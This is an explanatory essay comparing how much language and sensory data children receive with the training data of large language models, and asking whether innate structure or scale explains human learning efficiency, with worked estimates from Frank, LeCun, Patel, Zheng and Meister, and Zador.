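# Can more data and compute replace built-in structure in reaching human learning efficiency?

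## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People learn to speak from far less language than AI systems do. Most children talk in sentences by the age of three. By then they have heard at most about 30 to 40 million words each, an estimate that *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) takes from earlier counts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Converted to words, that is at least 600,000 times what a child has heard by three.

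Researchers call this a gap in sample efficiency, and they disagree about what would close it. Some expect general learning methods to close it with more data and computation. Others think that people start life with structure that accounts for much of their efficiency, and that machines will need an equivalent. The same disagreement comes up over driving, robotics and games, where people also need much less practice than machines. Part of the disagreement is a real one about minds and machines, and part comes from people using the same words for different things.

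### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection between them, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The connection strengths make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, though the model uses only 49 billion to process each token.

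Before training, the network's parameters are random and its output is noise. Training then repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program calculates which way to move each parameter to make the token that did come next a little more probable. It moves all the parameters slightly, then goes on to the next piece of text. This procedure is called gradient descent.

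Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that word is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Developers report the average loss over a large body of text. This average has a floor above zero because no model could predict every next word. It falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. Scaling means increasing the size of the model, its data or its computation without changing the method.

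Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in its training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes it in unusual detail. The team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage used most of the computation and gave the model most of its knowledge. The model then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks and scores the results, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Once a model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from instructions or examples in its input, which is called in-context learning.

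Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude from them. The series 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the amount added grows by 2 each time. A learner that leans towards one of these rules has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Without any such bias, it could not predict anything about cases it had not yet seen. People have many inductive biases. *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning* examines one of them, people's tendency to concentrate on slowly changing features of their surroundings when working out what brings a reward.

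Built-in structure is anything that shapes learning and is in place before the learner's own data arrive. An inductive bias is part of built-in structure if it comes from evolution or design, but not if it comes from earlier experience. A pretrained language model has a great deal of inductive bias, most of which it acquired from text.

### Sample efficiency depends on what one holds fixed

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Measuring it requires specifying the skill, the unit of data and the learner's starting point.

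Driving is a convenient example. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence. The self-driving system of the robotaxi company Waymo has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, and billions more in simulation. At an assumed average speed of 25 miles an hour, 200 million miles takes 8 million hours.

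| The person's experience | The car's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours of supervised driving | 8 million hours on roads | 160,000 to 1 |
| 50 hours of supervised driving | 88 million hours, counting 2 billion simulated miles | 1.8 million to 1 |
| 16 years of waking life, about 93,000 hours | 8 million hours on roads | 86 to 1 |

The ratios differ between rows only because each row counts experience differently. Including simulated miles makes the gap eleven times larger. Counting the person's experience from birth, on the grounds that a sixteen-year-old has spent her life watching things move, makes it nearly two thousand times smaller. None of these ratios compares sample efficiencies yet, because the table leaves out the skill gained in those hours. A Florida licence does not certify the skill needed to carry paying passengers through a city in a driverless car. Waymo's mileage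 is a running total that includes all the miles its cars have driven since they became good enough for public service.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the driving gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more, even after counting the teenager's sixteen years. He may be right, but Waymo's road miles alone would not produce that factor without also counting simulated miles or the data that Tesla gathers from its own cars.

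The contrast between the child and DeepSeek's model hides the same choices, including the choice of unit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb of 1.3 tokens to a word, but the ratio depends on the model's vocabulary. The K2 Team's smallest model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the larger ones have about 250,000, so the smallest breaks the same text into more tokens. Correcting for this makes only a small difference. A larger difficulty is that a child's words come with sights, voices and people who respond, while the model gets only text. For this reason, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that counting both in tokens at all may be misleading.

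The choice of skill matters too. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar tests, but on word meaning and knowledge of the world they gained less from the extra data than models trained on synthetic (machine-written) text.

A learner's starting point changes even within one childhood. Frank remarks that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times on a trip to the zoo and repeat it the next day. Both are learning a word, but the older child already has several years of experience with language.

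### Three questions in one

With these terms in hand, the title question separates into three.

1. Can a learner with little built-in structure reach human skill if it gets more data?
2. Can it reach that skill from human amounts of data if it spends more compute?
3. After long training, can it learn the next task from as few examples as a person?

A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Many arguments about "scaling" go wrong because one side is answering the first question and the other the second.

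Whether more data would be enough is a separate question from what the data would cost. More data has already been enough for much written work, since current language models carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision. Skills that have hardly been recorded are harder cases. Patel gives the example of robotics, where a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

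In the second question, the amount of data stays at a human level and compute, the number of arithmetic operations a learner performs, varies. A developer with a fixed body of text can use more compute by enlarging the network, going over the same text several times, or having a model generate further practice material from it. The last method makes compute harder to distinguish from data. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining text are synthetic. Patel describes reinforcement learning in similar terms, as using compute and an automatic checker to find good answers, then training the model on them. Whether such material counts as new data depends on where it came from. If the learner produced it from data it already had, it counts as added compute. If another model wrote it, it also carries information from the trillions of tokens that model was trained on, so the learner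 is no longer working from a human amount of data.

The third question concerns new-task efficiency: how few examples or attempts an already trained learner needs to master one more task. The trillions of tokens used in earlier training don't count here. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives the example of a child learning the rules of a new board game at school, which even children who have heard comparatively little language can do. Frank noted that models trained on human-sized amounts of text showed no in-context learning at the time, and that the ability seemed to appear only with very large training sets. If so, a model's ability to learn new tasks quickly depends on an enormous amount of earlier data.

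Patel thinks trained models learn slowly even so. He argues that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. He is referring to training a skill into a model's parameters. A model can also learn by reading and following a manual in its input, and it could learn quickly this way while still learning slowly through training.

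### Four places where structure can sit

"Little built-in structure" is a matter of degree. Even a network that starts with random parameters has a wiring plan, a procedure for changing its connections and a goal, all chosen by its designers. It helps to specify where in a learner the structure is, because two people who both believe in "innate structure" may mean different things.

Built-in structure can be part of a network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections. A convolutional network, a design for recognising images, applies the same small detector to every part of the picture. Once the detector has learned to pick out an ear in the top left corner, it can pick out an ear anywhere, without separate examples for each position. *Adaptive Tuning Curve Widths Improve Sample Efficient Learning* cites this as the most famous case where engineers reduced the data a network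 needs by fitting it to its task by hand.

Structure can also be built into the learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the connections. One such rule is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The learner predicts how much reward to expect, predicts again a moment later when it knows more, and uses the difference to correct the earlier prediction. It can therefore learn at every step of a game without waiting for the result. Neuroscientists later recognised the same rule at work in the brain's dopamine system.

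Structure can also be a drive or objective, which determines what the learner is trying to achieve or pays attention to. A language model in pretraining has one objective, predicting the next token. Transformer reports that babies only minutes old would rather look at blobs arranged like a face than at other patterns. This preference contains no information about any particular face, but it directs the infant's attention to the people it can learn most from. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesized in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain has many objectives, which differ between regions and change as a child develops.

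Finally, a learner may begin with knowledge. Some developmental psychologists hold that infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, the beginnings of a model of the world. Similarly, people can write facts or rules into a program. One medical system of the 1970s diagnosed bacterial infections with hundreds of if-then rules taken from doctors. Knowledge and architecture are not sharply distinct, because any innate knowledge in a brain would presumably have to exist as a pattern of connections.

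### The main positions

The argument is older than language models. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that adjusted its connections with experience, but by 1971 the field had turned to programs with hand-written rules. Neural networks became prominent again after 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet showed that neural networks at larger scale could outperform older methods. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and developers found that they could keep improving these models by making them bigger.

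Sutton's Bitter Lesson, which he drew from this history, is that general methods with plenty of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might scale to general intelligence with some innovation, but sees a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, also wants general methods but doubts that human text is the right thing to learn from. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn from their own trial and error.

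Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is largely the architecture. He wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next, rather than every word or pixel, and use those predictions to plan. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, would connect language models to a symbolic system, which represents things as discrete symbols and combines them using explicit rules.

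Patel believes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether" and that enlarging current models therefore cannot make up the difference. He thinks evolution is more likely to have supplied good objectives and settings for learning than stored knowledge. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind research scientist who now heads Convergent Research, was the first author of the 2016 paper on the brain's objectives. He also gives objectives a large role, but he doubts that people learn everything better than machines do. People may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, and worse suited to tasks such as predicting how a protein folds.

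In his 2023 article, Frank says the gap may come from structure provided by evolution, the richness of sensory experience, the give-and-take of conversation, or any combination of these. He adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers tend to give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

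## How much data a child and a language model receive

Language models receive tens of thousands to millions of times more words than a child, but the child can receive more data when sensory input is counted in bytes. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, and people on different sides of the dispute rely on different counts.

### Counting words

Psychologists estimate how much language a child hears by recording part of it and scaling up. In his 2023 article, Frank sets a rough upper bound of a million words a month, counting everything people say around the child. He bases this figure partly on a study by Brandon Roy and colleagues that followed a single child at home. For children in homes with little talk, Frank gives about 100,000 words a month, citing Elika Bergelson and colleagues' comparison of recordings of North American babies.

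At these rates, a person receives between 6 million and 60 million words by age five and between 30 million and 200 million by age twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which brings Frank's upper bound for a literate twenty-year-old to 400 million.

The transcripts cover much less than this. *Baby Scale* drew on recordings from 20 families, which supplied about 2.8 million tokens in total. One family supplied 725,000 of them, the most of any. A child who hears a million words a month would take about three weeks to hear that family's share. CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversations with children, holds about 29 million words of English from many studies. Totals for a whole childhood are therefore extrapolations, and the tenfold range between Frank's bounds reflects both real differences between homes and uncertainty in the estimates.

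The totals for models are more certain where developers publish them. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, one of the larger totals, and the K2 Team used 17 trillion. In 2025 Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Frank's 2023 examples were GPT-3, with half a trillion tokens, and Chinchilla, with about one trillion. People hear no more language than they did then, so the gap has grown by a factor of 30 or more in three years.

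The table below converts DeepSeek's total to about 25 trillion words, at 1.3 tokens to a word, and compares it with Frank's bounds.

| Person | Words heard or read | How many times larger DeepSeek's total is |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 4 million |
| Five-year-old, much talk at home | 60 million | 420,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little talk and no reading | 30 million | 850,000 |
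| Twenty-year-old, much talk and constant reading | 400 million | 63,000 |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by age 18. He assumes a rate of 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, which gives about 210 million words before rounding. He compares his estimate with training sets of "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens and calls the difference close to a million fold.

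Patel's ratio of "close to a million" is too high for most of his own range. Dividing 10 trillion tokens by 200 million gives 50,000, and dividing 100 trillion gives 500,000. A ratio of one million would require 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest total above. Some companies keep their totals secret and may train on that much, but the published figures suggest a ratio nearer 200,000. However, Patel's estimate of human input is high. His 2,000 words an hour is about the same as Frank's upper bound of a million words a month. For someone who grew up with little talk and no books, "close to a million" would be about right.

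Pretraining totals also exclude the text a model produces during reinforcement learning, and the child's totals exclude her own speech. Patel notes that in reinforcement learning a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, while a student works through a textbook problem once or twice.

### LeCun's count of what a child sees

LeCun thinks counting words misses most of what a child learns from. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he counted bytes instead. The largest language models of the time had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 terabytes at two bytes a token. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second.

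Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the assumptions behind the 20 megabytes: a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second. The full sum is:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is 1.15 petabytes, about 58 times as much as the text. LeCun rounds the ratio to 50. He concludes that most of what people know comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that text carries too little information to teach a machine how the world works.

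The number of fibres is about right, and 16,000 hours works out to a reasonable eleven hours a day. The figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second for each fibre is doubtful. Koch, McLean and colleagues measured the rate per fibre in guinea pigs in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006). They recorded from retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve, while showing the retina short films of natural scenes. The films imitated the ways an image moves across the eye, such as when the eye jumps or an object passes. Each film ran 60 to 100 times.

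Repeating the films let the researchers separate signal from noise. A cell that fires in many different patterns over the course of a film could be carrying a lot of information about it, but if the cell also fires differently each time the same moment is shown, some of that variety is noise. Subtracting the variety between repeats from the total variety leaves the information the cell carries about the scene, which was between 6 and 13 bits a second depending on the type of cell. Koch and colleagues multiplied these rates by the number of cells of each type and got 875,000 bits a second for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 fibres. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send somewhat under 10 megabits a second, which they compare to an Ethernet connection.

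This estimate for people is based on another animal and treats every cell as an independent channel. Neighbouring cells carry some of the same information, so the true total should be lower. Other measurements also fall well short of 80 bits. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell in awake mice, slightly more than the 6.2 bits from mouse retinas outside the body. Koch and colleagues' figure is therefore unlikely to be low just because they did not record from awake animals. A review, *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, lists an earlier guinea pig study with averages of 13 and 21 bits for two groups of cells, and a rabbit study with 2 to 3 bits in response to flashed spots.

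LeCun's figure of 80 bits a second is closer to the most a fibre could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that very strong stimuli can drive a ganglion cell to 50 spikes a second, at about 2 bits a spike. This gives 100 bits a second for each fibre and at most 100 megabits a second for the nerve. Ordinary scenes produce about a tenth of that.

### The sum with better figures

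LeCun also counts both eyes in full, although they see mostly the same scene. Assuming that the second eye adds 20 per cent is a guess, but a more sensible one than assuming it adds 100 per cent. The text figure needs updating too, because corpora have grown from 10 trillion tokens to as many as 40 trillion.

The comparison also depends on how the size of a token is measured. A token takes up two bytes, or 16 bits, in storage. But if the visual figure measures information, the text figure should too. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so a token of roughly four characters holds about 4 bits. The next table shows both versions up to the age of twelve.

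| | LeCun's 2024 assumptions | Revised assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 1.2 million, after allowing for overlap |
| Information per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Time awake by age twelve | 173 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual input by age twelve | 3,460 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
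| Information per token | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| Size of the text | 20 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| **Child's lead** | **about 170 times** | **about 15 times** |

The text comes to 20 terabytes in both columns by coincidence, because the newer corpus has four times as many tokens but each is counted as a quarter as many bits. The drop in the child's lead from 170 times to 15 therefore comes entirely from the smaller figure for visual data. If each token were counted at its storage size of 16 bits, the newer corpus would be 80 terabytes and the child's lead would shrink to about four times.

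LeCun has also revised his estimate, from a four-year-old having received fifty times as much data as a language model to the two having received about equal amounts, though he draws the same conclusion. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same. These figures are close to those from the revised assumptions, which give 80 terabytes of stored text and 86 terabytes of vision by age four.

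### Redundancy

Even the fifteenfold lead overstates how much more information the child receives. The estimate removes the predictable part of the text but leaves most of it in the visual input, because it doesn't account for overlap between neighbouring cells or the similarity of scenes from one minute to the next. If a child sees the same kitchen every morning, the estimate counts the signals from her optic nerves each time.

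In the version of his reply that Le records, LeCun grants that video is more redundant than text but says redundancy is "precisely what you need" for self-supervised learning. A self-supervised system trains by predicting missing or future parts of its data, without human labels. If no part of the data could be predicted from any other, as in random noise, the system would have nothing to learn.

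He is right that learning needs predictable data, but the number of bytes still does not measure how much a learner can learn from them. A learner that has not yet worked out that objects fall gains from watching a cup fall. After a thousand falling cups, the next one teaches it almost nothing, though it is still predictable and adds as many bytes as the first.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a blog post arguing the other side, points out that text is redundant as well, since people write about the same politics, sport and food day after day. By its estimate, a three-year-old would need to receive 474 kilobits a second over 47 million waking seconds to match the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Llama 65B, an earlier Meta model, at 16 bits a token. The eye easily exceeds that rate. For a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 13.5 megabits a second, slightly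 more than the revised figure for both eyes together. By this measure, a three-year-old has received far more data than Llama 65B and about as much as the largest published corpora contain.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman raised a different objection with LeCun, that language is already compressed because people have picked out what matters and put it into words. "The stove is hot" takes a few bytes, while a video of someone finding this out takes millions. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive, and that building or grasping something relies on mental models that have little to do with words. Both points can hold, because text may carry far more information per byte than video about some subjects but convey others poorly, such as how hard to grip an egg.

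LeCun told Fridman that his group at Meta had spent about ten years training networks to fill in missing parts of images and video, and that this had been "a complete failure" as a way of learning useful representations. The data was available, but the methods couldn't use it, which is why he prefers to predict abstract summaries. We can therefore infer little from a large amount of visual data until we know what kind of learner is receiving it.

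### How much gets past the eye

The amount of visual information also depends on where one measures it, because the optic nerve carries far less than the eye's light-sensitive cone cells pick up, and later stages of the visual system pass on less still. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones of one eye pick up about 1.6 billion bits a second. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives figures of one million bits a second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the layer of visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Its figure for the retina is about a tenth of what Koch and colleagues' work implies.

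Zheng and Meister focus on the far end of this process, where people act on the information. They estimate the rate in bits per second by counting how many different correct actions a person could have taken in a given time. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, which at one bit a character is 10 bits a second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first looks at it for 5.5 seconds to learn which of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in. That is 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. The record for memorising random binary digits is equivalent to 5 bits a second, and the record for a shuffled pack of cards to 18. The rates for reading, speaking and recognising objects are somewhat higher, at 28 to 50 bits a second.

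A person taking in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would receive just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a card champion, although the champion's actual rate would give about 7 gigabytes. Both figures are tiny next to a model's training data. The table below applies each rate to a child's first 200 million waking seconds and compares the result with the 20 terabytes of information in a 40-trillion-token corpus.

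| Point of measurement | Bits a second | Total by age twelve | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 40,000 terabytes | 2,000 times as much |
| One optic nerve at full capacity | 100 million | 2,500 terabytes | 125 times as much |
| Both optic nerves, natural scenes | 12 million | 300 terabytes | 15 times as much |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 25 terabytes | about the same |
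| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.25 terabytes | one eightieth |
| Behaviour | 10 | 0.25 gigabytes | one eighty-thousandth |

In the last row, the gap is again roughly as large as it is in words, partly because speech is one of the slow human activities in Zheng and Meister's list, with listening at about 13 bits a second.

The last row may be an undercount, because it measures what a person can report or act on, and a brain might also learn from information that never gets that far. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an old experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning that restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40) bits, or about 2. Zheng and Meister argue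 that other general statistics of scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take few bits to learn, because they are the same all over the visual field and the brain need not learn them separately for each spot.

I would not extend that argument very far, because the angle of edges is about the simplest thing to learn from images.

Recognising faces, cups and staircases takes much more than 2 bits, and the kitten calculation does not cover it. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious input could shape the brain's connections at a higher rate, but they know of no convincing account of how. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates.

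### Models that also see

Comparing what a child sees with the text a model reads leaves out the images, audio or video that many current models also train on. In 2024, LeCun described the usual method for images, in which a separate vision system turns each image into a list of tokens that the language model takes in along with the words. He regarded this as a hack, but the images still add to the data the model receives.

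The child's lead in data disappears when she is compared with machines that receive video. Waymo's cars have spent 8 million hours on the road, 500 times the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, and each car has several cameras running at once. The comparison holds even if Waymo did not train on all of the footage. But driving footage is much narrower than a child's experience, since it shows a lot of road and very little of everyday actions such as picking up a spoon.

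Patel tries to put everything into one unit by counting a person's sensory experience in tokens. He estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood. At 100 billion, that is about 260 tokens per waking second, and DeepSeek's corpus is still 330 times larger. By this count the model receives more data than the person, the reverse of the byte count, even though both counts describe the same human experience. The results differ because the token count depends on how much of each moment a token is supposed to hold, and there is no natural way to decide that.

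### The argument from blind and deaf people

Patel has another reason for discounting sensory data, which would apply however one measured it. Spelled out, his argument runs:

1. Vision supplies most of a person's sensory data, so blind people receive far less than sighted people.
2. Blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, apart from tasks that need sight.
3. If the quantity of sensory data explained human intelligence, losing most of it would reduce that intelligence.
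4. So the quantity of sensory data is not what makes people intelligent.

The first premise is probably true, but the evidence doesn't support a precise number. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* estimates 160 kilobits a second for hearing and 4 megabits for touch. At those rates, a blind child would receive about 100 terabytes by age twelve, still five times the information in the text corpus. However, the touch figure assumes four million receptors that each deliver one bit a second. Like a count of the eye's cones, it measures what the receptors could register rather than how much the nerves pass on.

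Sample efficiency is about how much experience people need to reach a given level of ability, but the second premise only covers the level they eventually reach. A blind child might take longer to form some ideas about space and still reach the same level as sighted people by adulthood. Patel's argument would be stronger with evidence on the pace of learning as well as the result.

The third premise is the weakest. A child who loses most of the bytes may still learn most of the facts, because the senses overlap. A blind infant can feel that a cup holds water, hear it break, and find that a toy is still under the blanket where she left it. She also hears sighted people talk about what they see. If vision is as redundant as the figures above suggest, a child could learn the same things about objects and causes from a small part of the usual sensory input.

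People who are both deaf and blind are a harder test. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, after perhaps 6,000 waking hours of both. People deafblind from birth never had those hours, but they are few, and the conditions that cause deafblindness often affect other abilities too. No human case removes contact with the physical world entirely, because even deafblind people have touch, movement and a sense of their own bodies. Their brains also evolved in ancestors who could see and hear.

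Patel's argument counts against the idea that a child learns quickly because a petabyte has passed through her optic nerves. But LeCun also holds that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which he says could even be simulated. A blind child has that grounding, so her intelligence is not evidence against that claim.

Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet are fully intelligent. This argument concerns language rather than total sensory data, which deafness barely reduces because hearing accounts for very few of a person's sensory bytes. Patel gives no word count, and a deaf child whose parents sign fluently may receive a great deal of language by sight, though she will overhear less. Frank's lower bound is stronger evidence for the same point, since hearing children in quiet homes reach adulthood after receiving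 perhaps 30 million words.

People can evidently manage with much less language than 200 million words, but they need some of it early in life. Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some spend their early years with almost no language they can perceive, which linguists call language deprivation. People who are first exposed to a full language late in childhood often have lasting difficulty with grammar.

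### Matching the count to the claim

Words are the natural unit of data for claims about learning language. Counted in words, the claim that a language model receives "a million times more data" than a person is fair for a young child in a quiet home but more than ten times too high for a well-read adult, so anyone making it should give the person's age. Adding the bytes of accompanying sights and sounds to a child's total does not show how much those sights and sounds help her learn the language.

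For claims about physical understanding, it makes more sense to compare a child with a machine that learns from video, and to measure their data at the same stage of processing. LeCun's calculation is useful here for a narrower purpose than his own, which is to show that a child receives plenty of data about how objects look and move. We therefore can't assume that she learned this from almost no data. The slower retinal rates in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* and in Koch and colleagues' work don't change that conclusion, since even 300 terabytes is a lot of visual data.

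Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second suits claims about what people deliberately study and can later recall, such as the contents of a law degree. At that rate, a person's total is a few gigabytes at most, and the gap between that and a model's training data is as large as when both are counted in words.

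## What people are born with and whether evolution counts as training

The counts so far all start at birth. One objection is that they should start much earlier, because evolution had been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before the child was born, whereas a language model starts training with random parameters. If evolution was humanity's pretraining, counting from birth leaves out most of the child's data, and the fair comparison for a newborn would be a pretrained model.

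Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, describe language model training as very fast evolution rather than learning. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues the same about gradient descent and treats the start of a session with a trained model as the model's "birth". On this view, only in-context learning is comparable to a child's learning.

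Evolution shaped the brain, but that alone does not support the objection that evolution counts as training. Pretraining leaves a model with an enormous set of learned connection strengths, so each baby would have to inherit something similar. That inheritance would also have to help with the skills being compared, such as speaking English or driving.

### What ancestors' experience can pass on

Animals inherit information that reflects how their ancestors fared. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. This comes close to a test proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines innateness as information present before an animal starts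 to develop, for instance in its DNA. He says that getting the same result with different DNA would refute the claim that a trait is innate.

Many animals can also do more soon after birth than learning could explain. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, colts walk within hours, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Zador concludes that animals learn in two nested loops. The slow outer loop is evolution, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring, and the inner loop is learning within one lifetime. Training an artificial network from random parameters has to accomplish what both loops do for animals.

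The amount of data in the outer loop depends heavily on who counts as an ancestor. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, imagines a single line of parents and children going back 100,000 years. At 20,000 words a day, they would have heard 730 billion words. Even if a child were credited with all of them, DeepSeek's corpus would still be 34 times larger. But natural selection acts on whole populations, and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10 million words each, they heard 40,000 times as many words as DeepSeek's corpus has.

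We can't infer much about what a baby inherits from either total. Children don't inherit the words their parents have heard. Selection responds to how many children each person has, a single number per lifetime, whereas a language model gets a correction for every token.

What people inherit also helps more with some skills than with others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, points out in *We need a field of reward function design* that people learn to drive with a brain designed 100,000 years before cars existed. One reader replied that engineers have spent more than a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human senses and habits. The reply is fair. Evolution contributed to driving indirectly, by supplying the good eyesight and quick reactions that people then built the task around.

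### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the size as 3 gigabytes, which is the size of the sequence stored as text, with one byte per letter. The smaller figure strengthens his argument that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model.

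Only part of the genome concerns the brain. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone says that people have a lot in common with yeast because so much of the genome goes into having a working cell. He has no figure for the brain's share. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only around a tenth of human DNA, which would leave about 75 megabytes for building the entire body.

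The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one bit for each, just "weak" or "strong", would take 12.5 terabytes, or about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador's calculation instead counts the information needed to say which neurons each synapse joins. Picking one target from 100 billion neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

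This is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

For a very small brain, the genome is large enough to list every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same calculation for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of all its possible connections needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

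People therefore can't inherit a table of connection strengths, but they can inherit rules for producing connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Much of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, seems to repeat similar circuits, so a few genetic changes could enlarge it. A larger brain may need less data because of its size alone. The genome is also large enough to encode learning rules and drives.

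### Building a network from a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck and suspects it is useful. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of the human genome, so evolution could have given people a bigger one. Wiring rules that have to fit into a small genome are likely to be general, and general rules are more likely to work in conditions that no ancestor met.

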